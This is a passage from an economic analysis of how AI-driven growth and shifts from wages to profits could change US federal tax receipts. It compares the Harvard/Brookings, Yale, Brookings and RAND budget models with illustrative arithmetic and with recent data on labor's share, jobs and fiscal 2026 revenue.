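So far in this example, AI has only added income. The same imaginary economy can show how much existing pay would have to turn into profit before total receipts fell. This calculation is also an illustration and does not come from the study.

Suppose $60 of the original $100 goes to labor and $40 to capital. If capital income is taxed at 15 percent, it yields $6. The other $14.60 must come from labor, at a tax rate of about 24.3 percent. Labor therefore supplies 71 percent of the tax in this example. Wenger puts labor's share of federal revenue at two-thirds, and Brookings' *Future tax policy* puts it at three-quarters, so the example is reasonably close to the real tax system.

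Adding the $35 of capital income from scenario 4 lowers labor's share of income from 60 to 44 percent, although no worker earns less. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe a similar fall in an extreme scenario, from 60 to 45 percent by 2030. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, points out that GDP in that scenario is about a third higher than without AI, which leaves total labor income almost unchanged. A falling labor share therefore doesn't by itself show that taxes on labor will bring in less.

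Receipts would fall only if existing wages shrank. Each dollar that moves from wages to capital income costs the Treasury 9.3 cents, the difference between the two tax rates. The $35 of new capital income brings in $5.25, so about $56 of wages, or 94 percent of the total, would have to move to cancel the gain. But if AI adds only $5 of capital income, the gain is 75 cents, and a shift of about $8 would cancel it.

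| New capital income from AI ($) | Extra tax ($) | Wages that must turn into capital income to cancel the gain ($) | Share of all wages (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 1.60 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 8 | 13 |
| 16 | 2.40 | 26 | 43 |
| 35 | 5.25 | 56 | 94 |

Receipts are thus most at risk if AI replaces many workers but adds little to output. The first row of the table is close to the official forecast from CBO, which expects AI to make the economy 1 percent larger by 2036. If all of that gain went to capital, shifting just 3 percent of wages to capital as well would wipe out the extra revenue. Elmendorf told The Center Square that he would assume a larger boost than CBO does if he were writing a forecast now, but added, "I don't think anybody can know."

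The result also depends heavily on the capital tax rate. If all capital income were taxed at only 10 percent, the study's rate for new investment, labor would have to be taxed at about 28 percent to produce the same total receipts. Shifting $20 of wages, a third of all wages, to capital income would then cancel the revenue gain from $35 of growth. If capital were taxed at 19 percent, the rate before evasion, shifting all wages would not cancel the gain. And if the wages became supernormal profits taxed at 28 percent, receipts would rise, because labor pays only 24.3 percent in the main example. Wenger similarly names two factors that determine the loss of federal revenue. One is the prices that companies charge for AI, including whether these are monopoly prices. The other is whether displaced workers find new jobs.

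### The shift that the study leaves out

Scenario 4 does not include this move from wages to profits. The number of workers falls by 6 percent and additional investment makes up for the lost work, so some wage income must become capital income. Dynan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they did not try to account for this. They think the effect on revenue might be small, because if most of the displaced workers had low wages, their average income tax rate might have been close to the rate on capital or even below it.

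This is plausible for the lowest-paid workers. The lowest-income fifth of households paid an average federal tax rate of 1.4 percent in 2022, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns for lower federal debt. But AI may not replace the lowest-paid workers first. Wenger reports an estimate that AI could take over 10 to 15 percent of Americans' working hours within 15 years. Lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals would be affected most, and they pay much higher tax rates.

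Even so, correcting the omission would leave the Treasury with a gain in scenario 4. If the missing 6 percent of workers had earned average pay, $3.60 of wages in the example would become capital income and the Treasury would lose about 34 cents, compared with a gain of $5.25. If they had instead earned three times the average and paid the top income tax rate of 37 percent on all of it, the loss would be about $2.40, still less than half the gain.

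The pay of people who keep their jobs matters more. The authors assume that these workers' living standards stay the same, apart from an increase in government services. But AI could hold down pay without eliminating jobs, for instance if employers could hand much of the work to software whenever staff asked for a raise. Because this would affect far more than 6 percent of workers, it could move much more income. In the example with $5 of growth, an average pay cut of 13 percent would cancel the gain in revenue, even if nobody lost a job.

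The result would also be worse if nothing replaced the work of people who lost their jobs, contrary to the study's assumption. Their wages would then disappear instead of becoming profit, and the government would lose all the tax on them. In the example, losing 6 percent of wages would cost the government 88 cents, and replacing that revenue would take $5.84 of new capital income. Total income would then be about 2 percent higher than without AI, but tax receipts would be the same. If growth were slightly lower, receipts would fall even though the economy expanded.

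Price and Suresh (2026) take this danger more seriously in their RAND report, *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*. In two of their scenarios, displaced workers do not find new jobs.

### When would the headline be true?

Receipts would fall in dollars if AI reduced wages substantially while adding little to national income. At the study's tax rates, the income shifted from wages to capital would have to be more than 1.6 times the new income that AI created. None of the four scenarios comes near this, because growth is too fast in all of them. The study doesn't support the headline, but it doesn't rule out a fall in receipts, because it didn't model the case in which one is most likely. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) reports that researchers at the Yale Budget Lab who modeled an AI boom also expect revenue to rise, though by less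 if the gains go mainly to capital.

A temporary fall is easier to imagine. When a company lays off an employee, it immediately stops withholding tax from that person's pay. Tax on the resulting profit can arrive much later, because companies can write off investments immediately and shareholders can defer tax on capital gains. During a rapid wave of layoffs and investment, receipts could dip for several years even if they eventually ended up higher.

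Capital income is also less steady than wages. CBO found that among the richest 1 percent of households, it fluctuated more from year to year than any other kind of income. Gains from selling assets reached a record in 2021, then dropped in 2022. If a government depended more on capital income, its receipts would vary more from year to year. For now, AI is increasing some states' receipts by raising technology profits and share prices, according to Marsden (2026), in *The States Getting a Tax Revenue Windfall From the AI Boom*. A fall in the stock market could reverse that increase even if AI's capabilities stayed the same.

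The milder claim, that receipts would fall relative to GDP, is true in scenario 4 and whenever most of the gains went to capital taxed below the current average rate. Congress could prevent that fall by taxing capital more heavily.

The "collapse" in the Russian headline is much harder to produce. If all wages in the example became capital income and the economy did not grow, federal tax would fall from $20.60 to $15, a drop of 27 percent. For AI to cause a larger fall, national income would have to shrink, or owners of capital would have to pay less than 15 percent.

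## What do other budget models find?

In 2026 at least three other groups of researchers estimated how AI would affect the US federal budget. The Budget Lab at Yale University and a second team from Brookings expect an AI boom to improve the budget, while researchers at RAND expect AI that replaces workers to reduce revenue. Much of the disagreement comes from their different starting points. Like Dynan and colleagues, the Yale and Brookings teams began with faster growth, and then looked at what could reduce the benefit. The RAND researchers began with AI taking over people's work.

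### How much revenue would a boom bring in?

John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab compared federal revenue in 2030 with and without fast growth from AI. If AI raises growth only slowly, revenue hardly changes, Axios reports. If growth is rapid, revenue is up to $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, higher than in CBO's 2026 baseline, according to the key findings that TaxProf Blog reprinted.

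The $216 billion gain accounts for a fall in labor's share of income. Iselin and Nunn estimate that the gain would be about twice as large, roughly $430 billion, if labor and capital kept their 2026 shares. Revenue would rise if workers' pay became more unequal and fall if it became more equal, for the same reason that revenue rises in the Harvard and Brookings study when the rich receive the gains.

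Axios puts GDP growth in the rapid scenario at 3.3 percent a year. That could be right, although it looks like a mix-up with the revenue figure, which is also 3.3. After four years of growth at that rate, the economy in 2030 would be about 6 percent larger than under the 1.8 percent growth that CBO expects. If income shares didn't change, revenue would also be about 6 percent higher, which is close to Yale's result.

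A falling labor share reduces the extra revenue from AI by more in Yale's model than in the Harvard and Brookings study. At the tax rates that Dynan and colleagues use, giving all the extra income to capital reduces the extra revenue by about a quarter. To lose half of it at those rates, some existing pay would also have to become capital income. In the earlier example of a $100 economy, that would mean AI adds $6 of capital income and about $3 of the $60 in wages also shifts to capital. Dynan and colleagues left this shift out of scenario 4. Yale may also use lower tax rates on capital, which would have a similar effect.

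Even the rapid scenario would do little to reduce the deficit. CBO expects the government to borrow $2.2 trillion in 2030, about ten times the extra revenue Yale estimates.

### Paying for displaced workers

An earlier Yale model, from May 2026, tracks federal debt and includes possible government spending on people who lose their jobs. In its most optimistic scenario, productivity grows strongly without mass unemployment, and debt levels off as a share of GDP, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). How much the debt outlook improves depends on how hard the transition is for workers and how much the government helps them.

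Fortune (2026) reported that, in the same model, neither of the scenarios it described would keep debt at its current level of about 100 percent of GDP. The two accounts are compatible, because a debt ratio can stop rising at a level well above today's. Fortune also reported that putting the budget on a sustainable path within 30 years would take $827 billion in tax increases, spending cuts or both. If that is an annual amount, as Fortune's comparison with past defense budgets suggests, it is about 2.6 percent of GDP, the same as this year's primary deficit. Yale's $216 billion in extra revenue would cover about a quarter of it.

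Martha Gimbel, the lab's executive director, told Fortune that AI was unlikely to be "some kind of free, infinite money tree". She said the result depended on how much productivity rose and how much the government had to spend in response. If AI put 6 million people out of work and the government paid each of them $36,000 a year, the payments would use up all $216 billion of the revenue from a boom.

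### Five effects that could offset a boom

The second Brookings team considered a wider range of costs. In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (2026), Ben Harris (Brookings), Neil Mehrotra (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis) and William Overcash (Brookings) simulated the budget over ten years in four scenarios. The first is an ordinary productivity boom with broadly shared gains. In the second, the boom disrupts the labor market, in the third it mainly affects health, and the fourth combines the other three.

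They found that a "once-in-a-generation" productivity boom could cut the annual deficit from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent by 2036. Brookings also describes the cut as about 5 percentage points. The figures probably differ because the first starts from today's deficit of about 6 percent, while the second starts from the 6.7 percent that CBO projects for 2036, which is almost 5 points above 2 percent. *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026) gives the improvement in dollars. The $2.2 trillion in the title matches a 5-point cut in the deficit for 2036 alone, rather than total savings over the decade.

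This is a very large gain for ten years. By a rough calculation that is not from the Brookings paper, GDP in 2036 would have to be about 26 percent higher than CBO projects to achieve it, if revenue kept its share of GDP and spending did not rise above the baseline. Less growth would be enough if revenue also rose relative to GDP, as it did in the 1990s. Bove cites earlier Brookings research finding that the internet boom raised annual revenue by 2.2 percent of GDP. With a similar increase, GDP would have to be about 13 percent higher, equivalent to 1.2 percentage points of extra growth a year. In scenario 1 of the Harvard and Brookings study, GDP is only 5 percent higher after a decade.

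The 1990s also complicate the claim that a shift toward capital must lower revenue relative to GDP. Capital gains taxes contributed the most to the rise in revenue that decade, because investors sold shares that had risen in value. But the budget improvement disappeared within ten years.

Harris and colleagues name five effects of AI that together could take back more than half of the gain.

Better diagnosis and treatment would let more people reach old age and live longer in retirement, so more people would receive Social Security and Medicare. In a highly disruptive scenario, the retirement-age population would be 3 million larger in 2036. Bove cites an algorithm that identifies hospital patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers have associated the algorithm with a 17 percent fall in deaths.

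AI could also make health care cheaper, so its total effect on health and pension spending is uncertain. In *The Fiscal Frontier*, Harris, Mehrotra and So (2025) modeled how AI could affect death rates, the price of care and the demand for it. Depending on these effects, the annual deficit in 2044 was up to 1.63 percent of GDP higher or up to 0.82 percent of GDP lower.

A shift toward profits and rising asset values could lower the average tax rate, as in scenario 4 of the Harvard and Brookings study. Bove cites a 2024 Internal Revenue Service (IRS) study that put the effective tax rate on capital gains at around 5 percent, while Dynan and colleagues assumed 9 percent. Using 5 percent instead would lower their combined rate on very profitable companies and their shareholders from 28 to 25 percent.

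**A smaller workforce.** In the disruptive scenarios, labor force participation falls by 3 percent and about 6 million fewer people work in 2036. Bove compares this loss to the one during the COVID-19 pandemic, though this one would probably be permanent. These people would pay less tax, and more of them would claim food assistance or disability benefits. By comparison, AI puts about 3 million people out of work in scenario 3 of the Harvard and Brookings study and roughly 10 million in scenario 4.

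Heavy investment in chips and data centers could raise the government's borrowing costs by raising the neutral rate of interest, the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Harris and colleagues put the extra interest at around $60 billion by 2036. That equals a rate increase of only about 0.1 percentage point on the debt CBO projects for that year. The CBO assumptions used in the Harvard and Brookings study imply an increase of about half a point, which would cost nearly $280 billion a year on the same debt. Some of the difference could be because the government would have less debt in a boom.

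Other countries might increase military spending to keep up with American AI, and the United States might respond. This arms race could add more than $350 billion to defense spending over the decade, or about $35 billion a year on average.

The offset is half of the $2.2 trillion improvement, or $1.1 trillion. Interest and defense together account for less than a tenth of that. If each of the 3 million additional retirees received $50,000 a year in benefits, the cost would be another $150 billion. On these rough figures, most of the offset would have to come from the smaller workforce and lighter taxes on capital, including any growth lost because fewer people work.

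If AI's side effects offset half of the gain, the deficit in 2036 would be a little over 4 percent of GDP. That could be low enough to stop debt from rising as a share of GDP. With debt at 110 percent of GDP and the economy growing by 4 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, a deficit of 4.2 percent of GDP keeps that share constant. Harris and colleagues expect the side effects to offset more than half of the gain and conclude that AI is unlikely to solve the country's budget problem by itself.

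### What if AI replaces workers?

Price and Suresh built four RAND scenarios that differ in whether displaced workers find new jobs and whether companies sell AI at monopoly prices or near cost. They applied the scenarios to a hypothetical economy in which AI replaces all human labor and to a transition in which it displaces 10 percent of the workforce. The Wenger brief summarizes this line of research for policymakers.

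The price of AI matters because it determines where the saved wages go. Suppose an insurance company replaces staff who earn $1 million with software. If a monopolist charges almost $1 million for the software, most of the wages become the monopolist's profit, which the government can tax. If many suppliers compete and the software costs very little, insurers will eventually have to cut their prices. The saved wages then go to customers instead of becoming profit, and the government does not tax what customers save on insurance.

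The table applies the tax rates from the Harvard and Brookings study to the $100 economy. It assumes that the displaced 10 percent of workers earned average pay, so their wages total $6. The amounts illustrate the scale and are not RAND's results.

| | Displaced workers find similar jobs | Displaced workers find no jobs |
|---|---|---|
| AI at monopoly prices | Temporary loss of tax, then extra profit to tax | Tax falls by $0.56, or 2.7 percent |
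| AI near cost | Temporary loss of tax | Tax falls by $1.46, or 7.1 percent |

The losses would be larger if AI replaced highly paid people first, as RAND's researchers expect. Price and Suresh say the shock to the budget would be equivalent to a recession even if everyone found a new job at similar pay. People without wages would also buy less, which would reduce the revenue of businesses that had not replaced anyone.

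When AI is cheap, falling prices create a further problem. If the $6 of wages disappears and prices fall to match, people can still buy as much as before in total, but national income in dollars drops from $100 to $94. Tax revenue falls by 7 percent in dollars but hardly changes as a share of income. Because debt is fixed in dollars, the debt of a government that owed $100 would rise from 100 to 106 percent of national income without any new borrowing. Price and Suresh warn that revenue could fall in this way even if real output remained stable.

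Their conclusion about monopoly profits is more debatable. They write that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor. That is about right for the best-paid employees, who pay 37 percent income tax plus Medicare tax on each additional dollar, compared with 21 percent for a corporation. But the comparison leaves out the tax shareholders pay. In the $100 economy, if that tax is included and there is no evasion, very high profits are taxed more heavily than average wages.

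Price and Suresh also overstate how much the government depends on wages when they say that 84 percent of revenue in 2024 came from individual and payroll taxes "collected from labor income". The Wenger brief's estimate of two-thirds is more realistic, because individual income taxes cover more than wages.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, considers the whole concern overstated. ITIF (2026) argues that the tax base would erode only if the labor share fell dramatically and for many years, because growth makes up for smaller declines. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. If the economy grows by 1.8 percent a year and the tax rate on labor stays the same, the labor share can fall from 60 to about 50 percent over ten years before inflation-adjusted revenue from labor taxes drops below today's level.

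However, revenue that stays at today's level would not pay for pensions and health care in an aging country. By the time the labor share fell to 50 percent, taxes on labor would already be down by a sixth relative to GDP. ITIF also assumes that displaced workers will move into new occupations, as they did after earlier technological change. Price and Suresh chose not to assume this, and in two of their four scenarios they examine what happens if that pattern ends.

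### Why the results differ

| Model | End year | Growth | Who gets the gains | Lost work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynan and colleagues, scenario 1 | 2056 | GDP 16 percent higher | Everyone, in proportion to income | None | Debt 39 points of GDP lower |
| Dynan and colleagues, scenario 4 | 2056 | GDP 35 percent higher | Owners of capital | 6 percent fewer workers, replaced by capital | Debt 49 points lower |
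| Yale revenue model, rapid growth | 2030 | 3.3 percent a year, according to Axios | Labor share falls | Not the focus | Revenue up to $216 billion higher |
| Yale debt model | Long term | Strong productivity growth | Varies | None, or major job losses with public support | Debt ratio levels off in the best case |
| Harris and colleagues, ordinary boom | 2036 | Once-in-a-generation boom | Broadly shared | None | Deficit about 5 points of GDP lower |
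| Harris and colleagues, with five offsets | 2036 | AI-driven boom | Shift toward capital | Up to 6 million fewer workers | Less than half of the 5-point gain remains |
| Price and Suresh | None | Not one of the two factors varied | AI companies or consumers | 10 or 100 percent of workers displaced | Revenue falls |

The results are in different units, so a larger number does not always mean a better outcome. A 5-point cut in the annual deficit helps the budget much more than a 5-point cut in the debt, because the government would save that amount again every year. Over eight years, this would lower the debt by about 40 points of GDP, even without counting the interest saved. Harris and colleagues' ordinary boom is far more favorable to the budget than scenario 1, in which a similar improvement takes 30 years.

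Growth explains most of this gap. Harris and colleagues found that the growth rate affected the deficit far more than any other variable in their model. Economists disagree on a plausible range for it. In Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. In their extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. They also surveyed American adults, whose median answers implied that AI would raise GDP by 8 percent and reduce cognitive employment by 4 percent by 2030. The boom in Yale's revenue model raises GDP slightly less, by about 6 percent if Axios reported the growth rate correctly.

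Dividing the percentage increase in revenue by the percentage increase in GDP helps separate the effect of the labor share from the effect of growth. The ratio is about 1 in scenario 1 of the Harvard and Brookings study, where everyone shares the gains. It is about 0.7 in scenario 4, where all of them go to capital, and between 0.5 and 0.6 in Yale's rapid scenario. RAND's scenarios have no ratio because the researchers did not begin with an increase in GDP. Their results still fit the pattern, since a shift away from wages lowers revenue whenever growth is too small to make up for it.

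The models differ most on lost work. Dynan and colleagues assume that the lost work still gets done and leave out the cost of extra benefits. Yale's debt model and Harris and colleagues both include more support for people without jobs. Price and Suresh add that most of the value of the lost work may go to consumers through lower prices, so it would not be taxed as income.

The Trump administration is more optimistic about interest rates than any of these researchers. It also assumes annual growth of 3 percent after inflation, while others expect 2 percent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026). With that growth, higher tariffs and lower interest rates, the administration projects that the deficit will halve over ten years instead of doubling. AI appears to be a significant part of the reasoning. But CBO and Harris and colleagues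 expect faster growth to push interest rates up, so an AI boom would make it harder to achieve both the growth and the lower interest rates that the administration assumes.

A model's time horizon matters because the benefits and costs arrive at different times. Most of the improvement in scenario 1 comes from spending falling a little further behind GDP each year, so very little of it would be visible by 2030. Layoffs and borrowing for data centers could affect the budget much sooner. A model that ends in 2030 or 2036 can therefore show a smaller benefit than one that ends in 2056, even if the technology is the same in both.

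Debt projections also depend on the baseline. In August 2025, The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* reported a CBO projection that an extra half point of productivity growth a year would hold debt at 113 percent of GDP. The investment firm Apollo suggested that AI could solve the US fiscal problem. Dynan and colleagues used CBO's 2025 work and the same extra growth, but debt in their scenario 1 reaches 136 percent of GDP and is still rising. They started from newer projections and assumed that discretionary spending would grow faster.

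### Is spending the real problem?

Many libertarians and fiscal conservatives argue that the debt comes from too much spending, so extra revenue from AI would not solve it. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason (2026) estimates that if a boom like that of the late 1990s added 1 percentage point to annual productivity growth, annual tax revenue would be $143 billion higher in 2028 and $834 billion higher in 2036. The 2036 increase is 1.8 percent of GDP, about what one would expect if revenue grew in proportion to an economy 10 percent larger than projected.

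Reason points out that the extra revenue from a boom on the scale of the 1990s would cover only a fifth of the $4.4 trillion deficit expected in 2036 under current policies. That deficit is about 9.5 percent of GDP. CBO's baseline, which assumes current law, puts the deficit at 6.7 percent of GDP, and the extra revenue would cover a little over a quarter of that.

CBO's projections only partly support the spending argument. Total spending rises by 4.6 percent of GDP between 2026 and 2056, but interest accounts for 3.7 points of that. Other spending rises by 0.9 percent of GDP, while revenue rises by 1.3 percent of GDP. These figures can't show whether the deficits behind the interest resulted from spending that was too high or taxes that were too low.

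The argument is stronger as a prediction about what would happen to the gains from AI. If the economy were 10 percent larger in 2036 and noninterest spending grew in proportion, the government would spend an additional 2 percent of GDP, slightly more than the $834 billion in new revenue. The primary deficit would be no smaller relative to the economy. Spending restraint also accounts for 30 of the 39 points of improvement in debt in scenario 1.

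Revenue still matters a great deal once AI changes who earns the income. Light taxation of capital adds 45 points to the debt in scenario 4, which outweighs all the spending restraint in scenario 1. Either cutting spending or taxing capital more heavily could offset that increase, and nothing in the models favors one over the other.

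## What do wages, jobs and tax receipts show so far?

The budget models differ on how much income AI will move from workers to owners of capital. Workers' share of US income is already at its lowest in decades by two common measures. "Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy" (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. But pay has kept growing in dollars, and so have the taxes employers withhold from it.

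### Workers' share of income

Gross domestic income is everything that people and businesses earn from producing the goods and services in GDP. It should equal GDP, but statisticians estimate the two from different data, so they differ slightly. The full headline of Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) ends with "for First Time Since 1929". Official records begin in 1929, when workers' share was also slightly below half, and 2026 is on track to be the first full year below half since then.

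News reports more often use a measure from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which GDN Online describes as the percentage of output that workers receive as compensation. The headline series covers only the nonfarm business sector and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own labor. This share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026).

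Other measures of labor's share have barely changed. National income leaves out depreciation, the value that buildings and equipment lose as they age. Pay and benefits were 61.4 percent of national income in 2022 and 61.5 percent in the third quarter of 2025, calculated from figures that the Federal Reserve (2026) published in January. Muresianu, in the Tax Foundation article *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, also subtracts taxes on production and finds that labor's share has stayed at around 70 percent since 1940.

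| Labor income as a share of | Latest figure (percent) | Earlier figure (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Gross domestic income | 49.6 (third quarter of 2026) | 50 or more in every full year from 1930 to 2025 |
| Output of nonfarm businesses | 52.8 (second quarter of 2026) | 63.9 (first quarter of 2000) |
| National income | 61.5 (third quarter of 2025) | 61.4 (2022) |
| Income after depreciation and production taxes | About 70 | About 70 since 1940 |

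The gap between the first and last rows matters for AI because data centers depreciate quickly. Suppose an economy produces $100 of output, and $20 of it covers depreciation and production taxes. Workers receive 70 percent of the remaining $80, or $56. If companies then buy more computer chips, which lose their value within a few years, depreciation might rise by $2. Workers would then receive 70 percent of $78, or $54.60. Their share of total output would fall from 56 to 54.6 percent, even though they still received 70 percent of the remaining income. Tariffs have a similar effect because statisticians count them as production taxes.

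Most of the long decline in the BLS measure happened before AI could have caused it. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the share has averaged 55.6 percent this decade. That is 8.3 points below its level in early 2000, and the total fall since then is 11.1 points, so roughly three-quarters of the decline probably came before companies widely used generative AI. The comparison is approximate because BLS has revised its data since it published the figure for 2000. GDN Online names weaker labor unions and globalization among the causes of the decline.

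The BLS share fell by 1.8 points in a year, from 54.6 percent in the second quarter of 2025 to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Between 2000 and 2025 it had fallen by an average of less than 0.4 point a year. Output has grown faster than wages during a productivity boom that AI may be contributing to. Corporate profits rose by 9 percent in the second quarter of 2026 alone, according to Crosby, so part of the drop could reflect a temporary surge in profits.

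According to Federal Reserve figures, wages and salaries grew by about 4 percent in dollar terms in the year to the third quarter of 2025, while national income grew by almost 6 percent. The payroll tax base therefore grew, but more slowly than the economy.

The cost to the Treasury is modest so far. The past year's 1.8-point fall in labor's share of nonfarm business output equals about $435 billion a year. In the earlier example of a $100 economy, the Treasury loses 9.3 cents on each dollar that moves from wages to capital income. At that rate, the shift would cost about $40 billion a year, or slightly more than 0.1 percent of GDP.

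### Jobs

There is little sign yet of the job losses that Dynan and colleagues assume in scenarios 3 and 4. Muresianu gives an unemployment rate of 4.4 percent and a labor force participation rate of 83.7 percent for people in their prime working years, both better than in most of the 2010s. Hiring for entry-level office jobs had slowed, but Muresianu thinks the case for AI as the main cause is weak. Muresianu also cites a Yale Budget Lab analysis that found changes in the mix of occupations similar to those that followed earlier technologies such as the personal computer.

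National averages can hide losses among particular groups. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) compares workers by age and occupation, using records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to employment in less exposed occupations. Older workers in the exposed occupations did not have a similar decline.

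*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) ruled out an average effect of AI on earnings or hours larger than 1 percent in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. But they ran their surveys in 2023 and 2024, and AI systems can now do far more work without supervision.

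Researchers also disagree about which jobs are at risk. Equitable Growth's *Tracking new research on artificial intelligence*, an August 2026 guide to the literature, describes two studies of companies with opposite results. A University of Maryland study found that companies investing in AI hired more junior workers and cut middle managers and senior staff. A University of Navarra study found that the share of junior positions shrank as companies became more exposed to generative AI, while mid-level positions increased. The studies measure different things, since a company can be exposed to AI without investing in it.

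Losing entry-level jobs would cost the Treasury relatively little at first, because beginners earn less than experienced staff and pay lower tax rates. The loss would grow if young people never got the experience they need for better-paid work. Cutting managers would cost it more from the start.

### Pay gaps between workers

The three scenarios with rising inequality assume the gains go to the richest fifth of households. Studies of individual workplaces and tasks often find that AI helps weaker performers most. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15 percent more customer problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved the most, while the best agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell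 slightly. In a randomized experiment, Cruces and colleagues (2026) also found that AI narrowed gaps between workers.

These results are good evidence that AI can make people's output more equal when they do the same task, but weaker evidence about income. An employer might raise beginners' pay, or it might stop paying extra for experience. Such studies also leave out anyone who lost a job or was never hired, and they don't measure how much of the gain the company's owners keep.

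Inequality could therefore fall among workers while rising between workers and shareholders. That would be worse for tax receipts than scenario 2, in which high earners receive part of the gains.

### Would new jobs protect labor's share?

ITIF expects displaced workers to move into new occupations, which would keep labor's share of income from falling far. Its *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* uses a simple model to estimate how far the share would have to fall before federal revenue fell. The model starts with a labor share of 57 percent, a tax rate of 17 percent on labor income and $4.7 trillion in federal revenue. If the share stayed the same, economic growth would raise revenue to about $4.9 trillion the next year. For revenue to fall below $4.7 trillion instead, the share would have to drop to roughly 52 percent within that year, or to about 21 percent by the tenth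 year.

ITIF calls such a collapse close to implausible. It points out that labor's share mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023 and fell by an average of only 0.1 percentage point a year, even as computers and the internet spread.

The 21 percent figure makes the tax base look safer than it is, because ITIF doesn't adjust for inflation. The model's growth rate is about 4.4 percent a year, and much of that is rising prices. If the same calculation uses CBO's forecast of 1.8 percent growth after inflation, revenue drops below its starting level once labor's share falls to 41 percent in the tenth year, which would still be a dramatic fall in that share.

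The model is too pessimistic in another respect, because it subtracts the tax on lost wages but does not add any tax on the profits that replace them. At the study's 15 percent rate on capital income, the tax on those profits would make up for most of the loss.

The latest data support ITIF's conclusion about revenue better than its claim that labor's share will stay stable. Labor's share as measured by the BLS fell by 1.8 points in one year, 18 times the average ITIF cites, though the two series differ. That is still far less than the five-point drop that would cut revenue in a single year. If the share fell at the same pace for ten years, it would go from 57 to 39 percent in ITIF's model, and revenue after inflation would end about 2 percent below its starting level, not counting any extra tax on profits. One year of data is too little to establish such a trend.

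ITIF's argument about new jobs is also incomplete. After 2000, output grew faster than pay, so labor's share fell by 11 points without a permanent rise in mass unemployment. The share could keep falling this way even if every displaced worker found another job, and many of those workers would earn less than before.

### Federal receipts in fiscal year 2026

The Treasury collected a record $5.40 trillion in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2026, according to *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years* (Burns, 2026). That was $169 billion, or 3 percent, more than the year before. Receipts had grown by 6 percent in fiscal 2025, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025).

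Revenue fell to an estimated 16.7 percent of GDP in 2026, half a point lower than in 2025, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026). In February, CBO had projected 17.5 percent. Wages were not the main reason for the decline.

The breakdown below covers the first eight months of each fiscal year and comes from CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for May 2026* (2026).

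| Source of revenue | October 2024 to May 2025 ($ billion) | October 2025 to May 2026 ($ billion) | Change (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld income and payroll taxes | 2,403 | 2,506 | +4 |
| Other income and payroll taxes, after refunds | 586 | 631 | +8 |
| Corporate income taxes | 298 | 210 | −30 |
| Customs duties | 81 | 189 | +132 |
| Other | 113 | 119 | +5 |
| Total | 3,482 | 3,655 | +5 |

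Withheld income and payroll taxes are the best early indicator of the tax base that AI threatens. By the end of June they were $115 billion, or 4 percent, higher than a year before as wages rose, according to Thomson Reuters' *CBO estimates FY 2026 budget deficit hits $1.4 trillion*. CBO combines the two taxes because employers send both in one payment, and the Treasury can't separate them accurately at first.

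The published figures for the deficit and revenue as shares of GDP imply that GDP grew by roughly 5 to 6 percent before adjusting for inflation, so withheld taxes lagged by one or two percentage points. The falling labor share could explain some of this gap, but so could the 2025 tax law, which introduced deductions for tips and overtime pay. The totals do not show how much each contributed.

AI may have raised the taxes that people pay directly rather than through an employer. These payments rose by $75 billion, or 9 percent, in the first eight months. They include tax on investors' gains, and AI companies have driven much of the rise in share prices. But they also include tax on rent, business profits and self-employment, so the increase is only an upper limit on the effect of AI stocks. The 2025 law lowered receipts. The total after refunds rose by only $45 billion, which suggests that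 refunds grew by about $30 billion.

Tariffs had a bigger effect on total revenue than anything researchers can trace to AI. At the end of May, customs duties were $107 billion higher than a year earlier. By the end of September they were $22 billion lower, because the Supreme Court had struck down many tariffs and the government had refunded $145 billion to importers. The refunds alone equal about 0.45 percent of GDP, which is close to the whole fall in revenue as a share of GDP.

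Receipts for a single month can be misleading. In October 2026, the first month of the new fiscal year, receipts were $35 billion, or 9 percent, lower than in October 2025, according to Lawder (2026), in *US starts 2027 fiscal year with record October budget deficit*. Customs duties fell by $12 billion. Taxes that individuals pay directly fell by $29 billion, because many Californians had paid in October 2025 after wildfires delayed their deadline. Other receipts must therefore have risen by about $6 billion on balance.

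### Why corporate tax fell while profits rose

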